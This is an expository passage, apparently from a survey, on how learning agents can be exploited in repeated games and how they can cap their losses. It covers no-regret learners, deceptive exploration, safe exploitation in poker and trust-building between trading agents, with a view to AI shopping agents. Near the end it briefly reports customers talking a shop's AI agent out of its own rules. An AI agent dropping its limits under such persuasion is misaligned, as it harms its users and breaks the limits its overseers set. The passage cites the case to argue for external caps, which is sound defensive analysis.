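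They left open whether a weaker condition would also protect a learner. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024) shows that it wouldn't, at least for algorithms that learn only from what each move would have earned. If such an algorithm's polytope swap regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds in some game, an optimiser can exploit it. The proof assumes that none of the learner's possible private situations in that game is too rare to matter.

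Stronger guarantees also have drawbacks. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) found that when two players both keep their swap regret low, at least one of them could earn significantly more if it stopped learning and committed to its Stackelberg strategy. This holds in almost every game where no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium. They also found games in which a player facing a learner with low swap regret does at least as well with a weaker guarantee as with a stronger one.

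An optimiser that doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to find its best commitment by experiment. Brown and colleagues describe a game in which the number of rounds this takes grows only polynomially with the number of moves if the learner has low swap regret, but exponentially if the learner is mean-based. In that game, the optimiser therefore finds its best commitment faster against the learner that is better protected against shifting tactics.

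*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) concerns how hard it can be for an exploiter to compute a good strategy against a learner. This difficulty gives learners limited protection, because an exploiter can profit without finding the best strategy. A bully in Chicken doesn't need to compute anything, and the plan that beat the three-move learner was to change moves once, halfway through.

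### Counting the opponent's reactions

Policy regret corrects external regret by counting the opponent's reactions. With C again as the comparison set:

policy regret = max over s in C of [ total payoff s would have earned, with the opponent reacting to s ] − [ learner's total payoff ]

Early versions worked only under strong assumptions. As Liu and colleagues explain, one assumed that each round's payoff depends only on the last few moves, but a single early move can affect an opponent's behaviour for much longer. A later version for games compared the learner only with fixed moves and assumed that the opponent's strategy hardly depends on recent history.

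The measure that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2026 relaxes both assumptions by comparing the learner with strategies that react to the history and change over time. It still needs limits on memory, so that players behave similarly after similar histories. They prove that without such limits, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds in the worst case. For example, a grim-trigger partner never cooperates again after a single defection, so the learner can't recover from one early mistake. One of their three algorithms also requires opponents to change strategy slowly, and another assumes access to a routine that can solve a hard optimisation problem. In experiments with games such as the Stag Hunt, where two players do best by cooperating but cooperation is risky, minimising their measures could lead to more cooperation and higher payoffs.

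Crandall's *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* defines "disappointment" so that minimising it is the same as maximising payoffs. No algorithm is guaranteed to eliminate it in general.

Policy regret accounts for how the opponent reacts to the learner's moves, but it can still be low for a learner that gives in. Against an extortioner with a fixed strategy, always cooperating is almost the best a victim can do, so a victim that does this has almost no policy regret while earning 1.91 a round. The same is true of the buyer who yields to a committed bully. Policy regret takes the opponent's strategy as given, but an exploiter chose that strategy because it works on this particular learner, and would have chosen differently against one that refused. Policy regret doesn't compare the agent's earnings with what it would have earned if it had been a different kind of learner from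 the start.

### Deception through exploration

An exploiter can also corrupt the agent's experiments. Many learners find out how to improve by making small random changes and watching the results. In *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026) show that an opponent with even a rough idea of these changes can use them against the learner.

Suppose a seller's agent raises or lowers its price by $1 at random each day to see what happens to its profit. Raising the price by $1 actually lowers its daily profit by $2, because customers go to a rival. But if the rival's price also rises by $1, the agent's profit goes up by $3. The rival sees each day's price before the customers do and moves its own price by $1 in the same direction. The agent then observes:

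apparent effect of raising the price = −$2 + $3 = +$1

So the agent raises its usual price. This loses it money, because the rival copies only the daily experiments and hasn't raised its own average price. If the rival manages to copy only half of the experiments, the apparent effect is −$2 + $1.50 = −$0.50, which is still misleading but has the right sign. Smaller experiments don't help, because both effects shrink together.

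In the general version, the learner's estimate of how to improve contains an extra term. This is the effect of the opponent's moves on the learner's payoff, multiplied by how strongly those moves track the learner's experiments. The opponent never touches the learner's measurements, and its information can be noisy, intermittent or distorted. Tang and colleagues prove that play then settles close to a new steady state, which they call the deceptive Nash equilibrium. After k rounds, the expected squared distance from it is at most:

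M/(δ²k) + Rδ²

Here δ is the size of the experiments, and M and R are constants. The rate is the same as for honest learning, so the learner can't detect the deception by looking for slow convergence.

The theorem covers two-player games with smooth payoffs and a single equilibrium, where players choose from a continuous range, such as prices. It doesn't cover Chicken, which has more than one equilibrium. It also requires both players to make smaller updates over time, and the opponent must not copy the experiments so strongly that the game loses its single equilibrium. Shifting the outcome doesn't always benefit the deceiver, but Tang and colleagues give conditions under which it does.

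They suggest that the learner could disguise its experiments with extra noise or stop acting in step with its opponent, but they leave a full study of defences to later work. For example, the seller's agent could change its price at unpredictable times, so that the rival can't respond before the first customers arrive. Hiding the experiments altogether is harder, since customers have to see the price.

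## Capping the loss in games of pure conflict

An agent that can't hide its experiments from an exploiter can still use a bounded-loss strategy, which lets it learn about a partner while keeping its total possible loss under a limit set in advance. These strategies are easiest to build in games of pure conflict, where one side wins exactly what the other loses. Poker is one example, and haggling over a price comes close once the buyer and seller have decided to trade.

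### A safe strategy and a budget for leaving it

In a two-player game of pure conflict, a player's security value is also what it earns in equilibrium, so game theorists call it the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that picks each move a third of the time averages 0 points whatever its opponent does, even if that opponent always plays rock. To do better, it has to play paper more often, and an opponent who notices can switch to scissors.

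McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, keep the safe strategy as a base and give the agent a budget for leaving it. They call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below the security value. Each round, the agent looks at all the ε-safe strategies and plays the one that should do best against its model of the opponent. Then it updates the budget:

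new ε = old ε + allowance + (expected payoff against the opponent's actual move − security value)

The expected payoff averages over the agent's own random choices, so a lucky win doesn't increase the budget. With wins worth 1 point, the allowance is 1 point in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. Over 1,000 rounds these allowances add up to about 7.5 points, which is the most the agent can lose in expectation.

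McCracken and Bowling tested this on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors programming competition, in matches of 1,000 rounds. Adding the budget significantly raised the scores of 15 programs and significantly lowered none. The weakest program's total rose from −19,674 to 101, while the strongest program's barely changed, from 4,123 to 4,116. The budget did occasionally reduce a program's winnings in individual matches. One program won 803 points against the weakest entrant without the budget, but only 279 with it.

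Researchers in this field use "exploitation" to mean profiting from an opponent's mistakes, so in their papers the learning agent is usually the exploiter. Their limits on losses also apply to an agent that only wants to learn what kind of opponent it faces, because the worst case depends on the agent's strategy and not on its motive. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that favours paper to test its opponent risks the same loss as one that favours it equally for profit.

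A player can learn some things about an opponent without a budget for losses. In rock-paper-scissors, a player sees every move the opponent makes, even while playing safe. In poker, a player can find out how the opponent responds to a raise only by raising, and some raises cost money.

### Losing a fixed amount to learn an unknown game

Sometimes the agent doesn't know the rules and its opponent does. For instance, a camera buyer might not know how a marketplace divides fees and refunds, while an experienced seller does. *BL-WoLF*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, judges learning by how much the learner loses instead of how long it takes. (BL stands for "bounded loss" and WoLF for "Win or Learn Fast".) An opponent might be happy to let the learner work out the game quickly if it could win a lot from the learner in the meantime. By this measure, a learner that loses almost nothing does better, even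 if it never works out the game.

The definition concerns a family of games. The learner knows the family but not which game it is playing, while the opponent knows both the game and how the learner learns. The family is guaranteed learnable with loss L if some learning strategy ensures that, in every game in the family and against every opponent, the learner loses at most L before it knows enough to secure the value of the game.

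In one example, two players each name a number from 1 to 1,000, and whoever is closer to a hidden target wins a point from the other. The opponent knows the target, but the learner doesn't. The learner always names the middle of the range that is still possible. Each time it loses, it learns that the target is on the same side as the opponent's number, so the range shrinks by at least half. The opponent can't win a point without revealing this, so the learner knows the target after at most ten losses.

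In other families, an opponent could keep winning by luck without revealing anything, so no such guarantee is possible. A weaker definition requires only that the learner's expected loss stays below L, however many rounds they play. To prove such limits, Conitzer and Sandholm divide what the opponent gains per round by the chance that the round teaches the learner something:

expected loss before the next lesson ≤ expected loss per round / chance of a lesson per round

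If a trick earns the opponent 0.2 points a round and the learner has a 25% chance of detecting it each round, the opponent gains 0.8 points on average before the learner detects it. Adding up these amounts over everything the learner has to discover gives a limit on its total expected loss. The approach works only if the learner has some chance of detecting every profitable trick, which is a strong assumption about human fraud.

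### Risking only what the opponent has given away

McCracken and Bowling's allowance lets the agent fall slightly behind the security value, and only its long-run average is safe. *Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012) removed the allowance, so the agent risks only what its opponent's mistakes have already given it. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that no agent could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023).

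The rule works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a budget k of zero.
2. Each round, it considers every strategy whose worst case is at most k below the value of the game, and plays the one that does best against its model of the opponent.
3. It sees the opponent's move and works out what its strategy earns on average against that move.
4. It adds that amount to k and subtracts the value of the game.

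The agent never plays a strategy that can lose more than k, so the budget can't fall below zero. The agent's expected earnings over any number of rounds are therefore at least the value of the game.

Conitzer and Sandholm's paper includes a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, a "dud", which loses to the other three. These are the agent's payoffs for its three sensible moves and for the safe mixture:

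| Agent plays | Opponent: rock | Opponent: paper | Opponent: scissors | Opponent: dud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A third of each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the opponent plays rock 20 times in a row. The agent can see the pattern but can't safely exploit it. The safe mixture earns 0 against rock, so k is still zero, and playing paper more often could lose to scissors. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays safe gains nothing from mistakes such as always playing rock, so it never has anything to risk.

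Now suppose the opponent plays a dud in round 21. The safe mixture earns 1 point against it, and k rises to 1. In round 22 the agent can play paper for certain, because the most it can lose is 1 point. If the opponent plays rock again, k rises to 2. If the opponent was setting a trap and plays scissors, k returns to zero and the agent goes back to the safe mixture, having lost only the point it gained in round 21.

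Ganzfried and Sandholm call a mistake like the dud a gift, which they define as any strategy that falls short of a best reply to at least one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. When a game has hidden cards, the agent assumes the worst case consistent with what it saw, so it never credits itself with a gift it may not have received.

Jeary and Turrini tried a close variant in a six-card version of Kuhn poker, in matches of 1,000 hands. The agent played first, a position for which the value of this game is about −0.061 chips a hand, and averaged:

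| Opponent | Always plays safe | Risks only gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 0.141 | 0.270 |
| Plays at random for 100 hands, then the best reply for 900 | −0.041 | −0.035 |
| Plays close to equilibrium | −0.061 | −0.061 |

The opponent in the middle row behaves like an exploiter who feigns weakness and then attacks. It could win back some of what it had given away, but it could not push the agent's payoff below the value of the game.

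### Hedging against a wrong model

An agent with a budget still has to decide how to spend it. The obvious choice is the best reply to its model of the opponent, but this can be disastrous if the model is wrong. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced a compromise called a restricted Nash response. The agent imagines an opponent who follows the model with probability p and plays freely the rest of the time, and it prepares for both:

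maximise over x: p × u(x, model) + (1 − p) × [ min over y of u(x, y) ]

With p at 0 this is equilibrium play, and with p at 1 it is the best reply to the model. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, when the model says that the opponent always plays rock, the formula gives:

| p | Agent plays | Average against constant rock | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | A third of each | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | 0.67 | −0.33 |
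| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | −1 |

The strategy in the middle row earns two thirds of the full gain with a third of the full risk. A simpler hedge is to toss a coin each round to choose between paper and the safe mixture. This earns 0.5 against constant rock and has a worst case of −0.5, so it is worse on both counts. The restricted response does better because it never plays scissors, which loses to rock, and plays rock often enough to limit the loss if the opponent switches to scissors.

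Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling tested the method in two-player Texas Hold'em. Its strategies were much more robust than best replies to a model and still took advantage of a suspected tendency. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling later applied p at each decision instead of once for the whole game, so the agent can rely on its model more in some situations than in others.

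The choice of p alone doesn't determine the worst-case loss. The same value of p may risk a small loss against one model and a large loss against another, so the agent has to measure the risk separately.

### Checking each strategy before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, published a method in July 2026 that does this measurement for every strategy before the agent uses it. They tested it mainly on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. The agent has a budget of 0.15 chips a hand and begins with an equilibrium strategy. It then proceeds like this:

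1. After every hand, it counts how often the opponent has checked, called, raised or folded in each of 12 kinds of situation.
2. It puts a confidence interval around each frequency. A frequency counts as a mistake only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The chance of even one false alarm during a match is at most about 5%.
3. It builds a model of the opponent from equilibrium play plus the confirmed mistakes, assuming that each mistake is as small as the data allow.
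4. At six points in an 800-hand match, it computes restricted responses to this model for several values of p.
5. For each of these, it works through the entire game to find how much a perfect opponent could win. It plays the strategy only if that loss is within budget.

The last step doesn't use the model. A wrong model can make the agent miss a profit or choose an unprofitable strategy, but it can't raise the expected loss above the limit. The limit holds even if the opponent knows the strategy and adapts to it.

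Restricted responses also offered a good trade-off between gain and exploitability in this game. Against one opponent that called too often, the response at p = 0.5 captured 46% of the gain of a full best reply, with only 6% of its exploitability. These figures assume that the agent knows exactly how the opponent plays.

For the main test, the agent had to learn this during the match. It faced 24 scripted opponents, half of which made one or two glaring errors while the other half made small errors everywhere. Li and Huang compared several methods by their average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the match:

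| Method | Gain per hand | Largest worst-case loss per hand |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rule: play the full best reply once test hands have proved profitable | 0.034 | Not certified |
| Best reply to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p always 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best reply with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

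Their method gained 6.2 times as much as the all-or-nothing rule, which lost money against three opponents because it kept paying for inconclusive test hands. But most of this advantage doesn't come from the certificates, since a restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 gained nearly as much and happened to stay within budget. On a smaller set of opponents, fixing p at 0.7 led to a worst case of 0.248, well over the limit. The certificates are meant to rule out such a result in advance.

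Loss budgets matter most against an opponent who sets a trap. In one test, the opponent played badly until the agent began to take advantage, then switched to the best reply. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand with a budget and 1.25 without one. Li and Huang ran three kinds of adaptive opponent in each of three games, 36,000 hands in all, and never found an expected loss that exceeded the certified limit by more than the tolerance of 0.005 chips. Since the limit follows from the definition of the worst case, this mainly checks that the software does what the proof assumes.

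### Too little evidence in a short match

Even with the certificates, the agent earned only about 18% of what it would have earned with perfect knowledge. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) writes that opponent modelling has so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information. Li and Huang's results show one reason for this, as the agent often couldn't confirm a mistake before the match ended.

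An opponent might make a certain move 28% of the time when the equilibrium frequency is 10%. By Li and Huang's formula, the confidence interval after 100 observations extends about 23 percentage points either way, and the opponent would have to be more than 33 points off to count as making a mistake. This one is only 18 points off. After 1,000 observations the interval extends about 7 points either way, which is just narrow enough to count the 18-point difference as a mistake. But 800 hands provide only 40 to 155 observations of each kind of situation.

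Longer matches help the agent confirm opponents' mistakes. With a version of the test suited to longer matches, it confirmed mistakes in 1 of the 12 opponents with small, scattered errors after 800 hands, in 5 after 2,400 and in 7 after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc with five card ranks instead of three, the figures were 0, 1 and 4.

Large mistakes can also go unnoticed if they are rare. In the five-rank game, Li and Huang created three opponents that blundered badly in a situation that seldom came up. A perfect reply would have won at least 1.30 chips a hand, but the agent won nothing extra in 800 hands because it never saw enough examples of the blunder. It stayed with equilibrium play, which was safe but taught it very little about these opponents.

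The same is true of the seller who fails to deliver 10% of the time instead of 5%. A cap reduces the buyer's losses while it identifies such a seller, but identification still takes about 223 dealings. A buyer that leaves after ten purchases has been careful throughout but still doesn't know whom it was dealing with.

### Where the guarantees stop

All these limits apply to expected losses, and actual losses can be larger. Someone who plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a perfectly safe strategy will finish more than 8 points behind about 15% of the time, through bad luck alone. In McCracken and Bowling's tournaments, one program with the budget lost to the strongest entrant by an average of 14 points, although its expected loss could not exceed 7.5. Luck could easily explain the difference, but an agent that manages somebody's savings needs a limit on its actual losses.

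The methods also cap different things. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule limits the total expected loss, so the agent's expected winnings never drop below the value of the game. Li and Huang's budget applies to each hand. At 0.15 chips a hand, it permits an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands and 750 over 5,000. An agent that needs a limit on the total would have to shrink its per-hand budget as it used up that total.

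The calculations also require a game small enough to solve. Leduc has 288 distinct decision situations, and finding the worst case of one strategy takes about 3 thousandths of a second. Two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em has around 10^161 decision points, according to Jeary and Turrini, so programs can only approximate its equilibrium and their starting strategy is already exploitable. One answer is to lower the standard. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game in Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule with the worst case of the agent's starting strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) requires only that adapting to an opponent doesn't make the agent more exploitable. Both standards are workable in large games, but how well they protect the agent depends on its starting strategy. Nobody could compute a worst case for a camera sale, because there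 is no complete list of possible moves.

McCracken and Bowling add that their guarantee fails when moves have effects beyond the immediate payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, each round is the same game regardless of what happened in the last one. But when a shopping agent gives away its user's address, it changes every later round, and a payoff table that omits this effect will understate the loss.

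The proofs also assume two players. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that the worst several opponents can do is collude and act as one. A player can therefore still be guaranteed a minimum, but it may be very low when everyone else in a market is assumed to collude. Jeary and Turrini note that researchers don't yet agree on what the best strategy is in small games with more than two players.

Pure conflict is the most restrictive assumption for an agent that trades. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini extend restricted responses to games where both sides can gain, using a safety margin based on how much risk the agent will tolerate. The margin matters far more in these games than in poker. In the prisoner's dilemma, only constant defection guarantees the security value, so an agent with no margin would never pay a seller first, even for a small order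 meant to test whether it could raise the stakes later. This agent would never lose a camera or a payment to an exploiter, but it would also never complete a sale with an equally cautious agent.

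## Capping the loss where both sides can gain

A camera buyer has to risk something to complete a sale, because somebody must pay or ship first. The buyer can still limit its losses by choosing how much to risk with each seller and when to risk more.

### How mistakes break tit-for-tat's limit

Tit-for-tat never ends up more than 1 point below the security value. Before a partner can betray it a second time, the partner must cooperate in a round when tit-for-tat defects, which earns tit-for-tat 5 points.

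This limit holds only if the agent reads every move correctly. Suppose it faces a constant defector and mistakes 5% of defections for cooperation. After each mistake it cooperates again and loses another point, so its expected loss over n rounds is:

1 + 0.05 × (n − 1)

That comes to about 51 points over 1,000 rounds, and it keeps growing.

Mistakes also spoil cooperation between honest partners. If two tit-for-tat players each occasionally make the wrong move, in the long run they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes. Their average score falls from 3 points a round to 2.25, and rarer mistakes only delay this. The usual remedy is to forgive some defections, but an agent that forgives one in ten loses about a tenth of a point a round to a constant defector, so its total loss again grows without limit.

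Even without mistakes, tit-for-tat limits only the number of betrayals. If the first deal is for a $3,000 lens, a single betrayal costs $3,000.

### Starting small

An obvious precaution is to keep the stakes of the first deal low. In Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, two partners jointly set the stakes, and each chooses whether to cooperate or betray without knowing whether the other is trustworthy. In the most efficient equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow, and players soon reveal whether they are trustworthy. This quick sorting contrasts with Watson's result under a strict condition on renegotiation.

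Trustworthy partners in this model can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a buyer's agent believes that only 1% of sellers are trustworthy, and that finding one would be worth $200 over time. An opening order of s dollars is worth the risk if:

0.01 × $200 > 0.99 × s

So the agent can still afford a first order of about $2. A more pessimistic agent would start with a smaller order.

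Rising stakes also give a partner a reason to keep behaving well, because future deals are worth more than the current one. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson explain in *Starting Small* (2016) that in most models of growing partnerships, this incentive keeps impatient players behaving well. They also cite evidence from Rauch and Watson that starting small helps commercial relationships develop in poorer countries.

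Biologists have studied a simple rule of this kind, called raise-the-stakes. A player using it invests the minimum at first, then a little more each time the partner matches or exceeds its investment, as Van den Bergh and Dewitte describe in *The robustness of the "Raise-The-Stakes" strategy*. Roberts and Sherratt introduced the strategy in 1998, and in their simulations it led to cooperation even with cheats in the population.

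Killingback and Doebeli objected that raise-the-stakes evolves into a defector. Doebeli and Knowlton (1998), in *The evolution of interspecific mutualisms*, found a similar problem with tit-for-tat. When the amounts that partners exchange can evolve, they shrink to zero. In their model, cooperation between species requires that investing more in a partner brings larger returns. These objections concern populations in which successful strategies spread, so they matter if companies keep copying whichever shopping agent earns the most, but matter less if a designer sets the rule and leaves it alone.

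Van den Bergh and Dewitte tested how people raise stakes. In each of ten rounds, 57 students each received 10 coins and chose how many to give to a partner, who received double that amount. The students didn't know that the partner was a computer program. One version copied the student's previous gift, and the other gave one coin less. Students gradually gave more to the copying program and less to the one that undercut them.

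A student who kept every coin and received nothing would have earned 100, while two players who gave everything would have earned 200 each. Students averaged 162.6 with the copying program, slightly less than its 165.1, because a player who raises the stakes gives more than they get back in that round. With the undercutting program they averaged 131.9, about the same as the program's 131.1. Their caution therefore stopped this program from getting ahead of them, but they lost much of what cooperation could have earned them.

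When the researchers warned students that a faulty connection might alter their choices, the students became less willing to raise the stakes with either program. The researchers never changed a choice, so the possibility of mistakes alone made the students more cautious.

### How small the first deal should be

Andreoni and colleagues let people choose how to split stakes of 10 tokens between two prisoner's dilemmas with the same partner. In each game, a player could either take the tokens at stake or give the partner three times as many. Cooperating therefore cost a player the tokens at stake in that game, whatever the partner did.

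Each session had 22 people, who played one of these pairs of games per round and changed partners after each round. Two sessions had 20 rounds and one had 40. Before each round, both players proposed how much to put into the first game, and the computer chose one of the proposals without revealing whose it was. The researchers compared the 20-round sessions with five earlier ones in which the computer had set the split at random.

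In both versions, pairs earned the most when about 35% of the stakes were in the first game. Many players learned to start small. In the 20-round sessions, the share of players who put less than half the stakes into the first game on average rose from 36% in the first six rounds to 54% in the last six. In the longer session, the share rose from 45% to 64%.

During the last ten rounds of the shorter sessions, pairs earned about 2.5 tokens more when players chose the split than when the computer did, a gain of 10%. Better splits explain only part of the gain. About 1.3 tokens remained after allowing for the split, although this wasn't significant under the most conservative of three tests. The researchers suggest that proposing a sensible split signals an intention to cooperate.

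Starting small didn't solve the problem, though. Pairs with random splits averaged about 24 tokens in those last rounds, while two constant defectors would have earned 20 and two constant cooperators 60. Even with a 10% improvement, pairs missed most of the possible gain.

The experiment also shows why the first deal shouldn't be too small. If it involves only 1 token, an exploiter can appear honest at a cost of 1 token and then betray the partner when 9 are at stake. If it involves 4, appearing honest costs 4 tokens and only 6 are at stake later. Similarly, a seller who plans to keep the payment for a $2,000 camera without delivering it would be willing to deliver a $2 lens cap first to gain the buyer's trust.

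### Risking only what the partnership has earned

Starting small puts a limit on the first loss, but the total also depends on how fast the stakes grow. Suppose the camera agent starts with a $1 deal, and that each deal its partner honours earns it half the stake. If the partner betrays it, the agent loses the whole stake. One agent doubles its stake after every honoured deal. Another never stakes more than $1 plus everything it has gained from that partner so far:

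| Deals honoured so far | Doubling: next stake | Doubling: overall result if betrayed | Limited: next stake | Limited: overall result if betrayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | −$1 | $1 | −$1 |
| 5 | $32 | −$16.50 | $7.59 | −$1 |
| 10 | $1,024 | −$512.50 | $57.67 | −$1 |

If the stakes double, a patient exploiter's prize is always more than twice the agent's earlier gains from that partner. With the limit, the stakes grow by half after each deal, and the partner can never leave the agent more than $1 worse off overall. Like Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule for poker, the limit lets the agent risk its past gains, but here those gains come from honest trade rather than an opponent's mistakes.

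How fast stakes can safely grow depends on the profit margin. At a 50% margin, the agent can stake $100 after 12 honoured deals, but at 5% it needs 95, more than most people will ever make with one camera shop.

The rule also lets the exploiter take $57.67 after ten honest deals. The agent could have kept nearly all of that money by stopping earlier. The rule also requires the agent to measure its gains correctly. If the seller overstated the quality of the first ten items, the agent has been raising its stakes based on profits it never made.

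Damer and Gini's agent hedges between a prediction of its partner's behaviour and the chance that the partner will play the best reply instead. Its safety margin has a similar weakness to McCracken and Bowling's budget, because both grow whenever the agent earns more than the security value.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each round of mutual cooperation earns the agent 3 points instead of 1, which adds 2 points to the margin. After 50 rounds the margin exceeds 100 points. If the partner then begins to defect, the agent loses only 1 point each time it cooperates, so the margin alone would let it keep cooperating for more than 100 rounds. To stop sooner, the agent has to notice that its prediction is wrong.

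Damer and Gini tested several methods in a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors where some combinations of moves benefit both players. One opponent watched for 50 rounds and then played the best reply to what it had seen. By then, the agent had built up a large margin and become confident that its opponent wasn't looking for the best reply. Neither safeguard helped until the agent's predictions caught up with the opponent's new behaviour. An algorithm that made no predictions and only adjusted towards higher rewards reacted sooner. A designer could reduce the problem by capping the margin or counting only recent gains, but the agent would then take fewer profitable risks with honest partners.

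### One exploiter with a thousand names

A limit of $1 per partner protects the agent only if the agent can tell partners apart. If one person opens 1,000 accounts and keeps a $1 payment under each name, the agent loses $1,000 without breaking its rule.

The agent could apply the rule to newcomers as a group, staking at most $1 plus its total gains from all of them. If it deals with newcomers one at a time, it can lose at most $1 to them in total, however many names they use. But if the first newcomer takes the dollar, the agent can't deal with any others, which is an extreme case of the hot stove effect.

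Friedman and Resnick analysed the losses from such distrust in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). When people can change their names for free, a community can still sustain cooperation by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment until they have built up a good record. A cheat who starts again under a new name has to go through this again. Honest newcomers get the same poor treatment, and Friedman and Resnick prove that in their model of a large community where people sometimes make mistakes, no other equilibrium does significantly better.

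Testing sellers can cost more than the cheating it prevents. If 10,000 honest sellers each lose $3 of profit while buyers test them, they lose $30,000 in total, compared with the $1,000 a cheat could have taken. But if buyers dropped their precautions, cheats would open many more accounts and take larger payments.

Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. The first is an entry fee of more than $1, which would make it unprofitable to open an account just to steal $1. But the fee would also keep out honest people who expect to earn very little, and it wouldn't deter an exploiter willing to complete ten honest deals for a $57.67 prize. The second is for an authority to give each person one free pseudonym that they can't replace. With suitable encryption, even the authority wouldn't know which pseudonym belongs to whom. This would stop a cheat from starting again without making everyone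 trade under their real name, but someone would have to check that nobody collects two pseudonyms.

### An algorithm that adapts but punishes bullies

Limiting stakes doesn't help an agent whose partner keeps every promise but insists on unfair terms. The algorithm in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, called Lead and Follow Fairly (LAFF), deals with this problem. It divides partners into three classes and sets itself a different goal for each:

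| Class | How the partner behaves | What LAFF aims to earn |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Uses a fixed strategy that depends on the last few rounds | The most that any strategy could earn against it |
| Follower | Learns the best reply to a steady partner, if that reply pays it enough | A fair bargain, or more if the follower accepts anything |
| Adversarial | May do anything | The security value |

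The fair bargain maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values. In the prisoner's dilemma it is steady cooperation, and in Chicken it is taking turns.

LAFF doesn't know which class it faces, so it switches between four sub-strategies:

- The follower learns the best reply to the partner by trial and error.
- The bully insists on the enforceable bargain that is best for LAFF.
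- The fair leader sticks to the fair bargain and punishes any departure from it.
- The safe player secures the security value.

LAFF tries its strategies in the order follower, bully, follower, fair leader, follower, safe player. Each stage has a target, and the targets fall from the bully's bargain to the fair bargain and finally the security value. LAFF moves to the next stage if its average reward is below the current target by more than an allowance for chance, which shrinks over time. The follower appears three times because the best reply to a fixed strategy might earn more than the bully's bargain, or an amount between any two of the targets.

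The punishments come from two checks and a rule. If the follower earns less than a fairness threshold that the designer chose, LAFF treats this as evidence of bullying and acts as the fair leader instead. It does the same if its partner earns more than a fair share from the safe player. The fair leader then withholds cooperation until the partner has kept to the bargain for a certain number of rounds, which it calculates as:

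rounds of punishment ≥ (one-time gain from cheating + a small margin) / (fair payoff − security value)

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheats gains 2 points once, then loses at least 2 points in each round of punishment. With the small margin, two rounds are enough.

DiGiovanni and Tewari prove two results that hold with high probability. First, over T rounds, LAFF's regret against each class grows at most about as fast as T^(2/3), so its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Second, a partner with a fixed strategy that holds LAFF below the fairness threshold can't average more than its own fair share in the long run, so it gains nothing by bullying LAFF instead of agreeing to the fair bargain.

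Both results require that the game have a fair bargain LAFF can enforce and that both players know the payoffs. The guarantee for adversarial partners excludes those who earn more than a fair share from the safe player, because LAFF punishes them even when this lowers its own reward. The total loss also has no fixed limit. T^(2/3) is 100 for 1,000 rounds and 10,000 for a million, so the total can keep rising while the average per round falls.

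The researchers ran LAFF and seven other algorithms against each other in 11 games of 200,000 rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1. When the bully moved as player 1, the results were:

| Player 2 | Bully's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| A standard learner (Q-learning) | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| LAFF | 0.61 | 0.49 |

LAFF took away a third of the bully's earnings, but it also earned less than the learner that gave in. Using LAFF is therefore worthwhile only if it leads people not to use bullies. Two copies of LAFF averaged 0.77 and 0.74, and neither side could have done better by switching to one of the other algorithms. But the same was true of a bully paired with the standard learner, so the results don't guarantee that people would choose LAFF.

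In three of the games, LAFF's regret kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds against some partners it should have handled well. DiGiovanni and Tewari suspect that the tests for switching were hard to tune, or that the games were too short. Two companies' pricing agents that trade once a second would play 200,000 rounds in just over two days, but a camera buyer would never play that many.

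### Limits outside the agent

All these methods depend on the agent following its own rules, but customers of Anthropic's office shop talked an agent out of its rules. A spending cap that the agent can't change still works after someone persuades the agent that the cap no longer applies.

Payment companies began to build such limits for AI agents in 2025. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published that September, uses signed digital "mandates" to record what a user has authorised. For purchases made while the user is away, a mandate can include a maximum price and an expiry date. Stripe introduced payment tokens for AI agents the same month. Each token works with only one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time.

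A monthly cap of $200 limits the total loss because it applies to all money leaving the user's account, whoever receives it. A cap on each payment doesn't, since the exploiter with 1,000 names can collect 1,000 payments. However, if an exploiter uses up the monthly allowance on the first, the agent can't buy anything from honest sellers until the next month.

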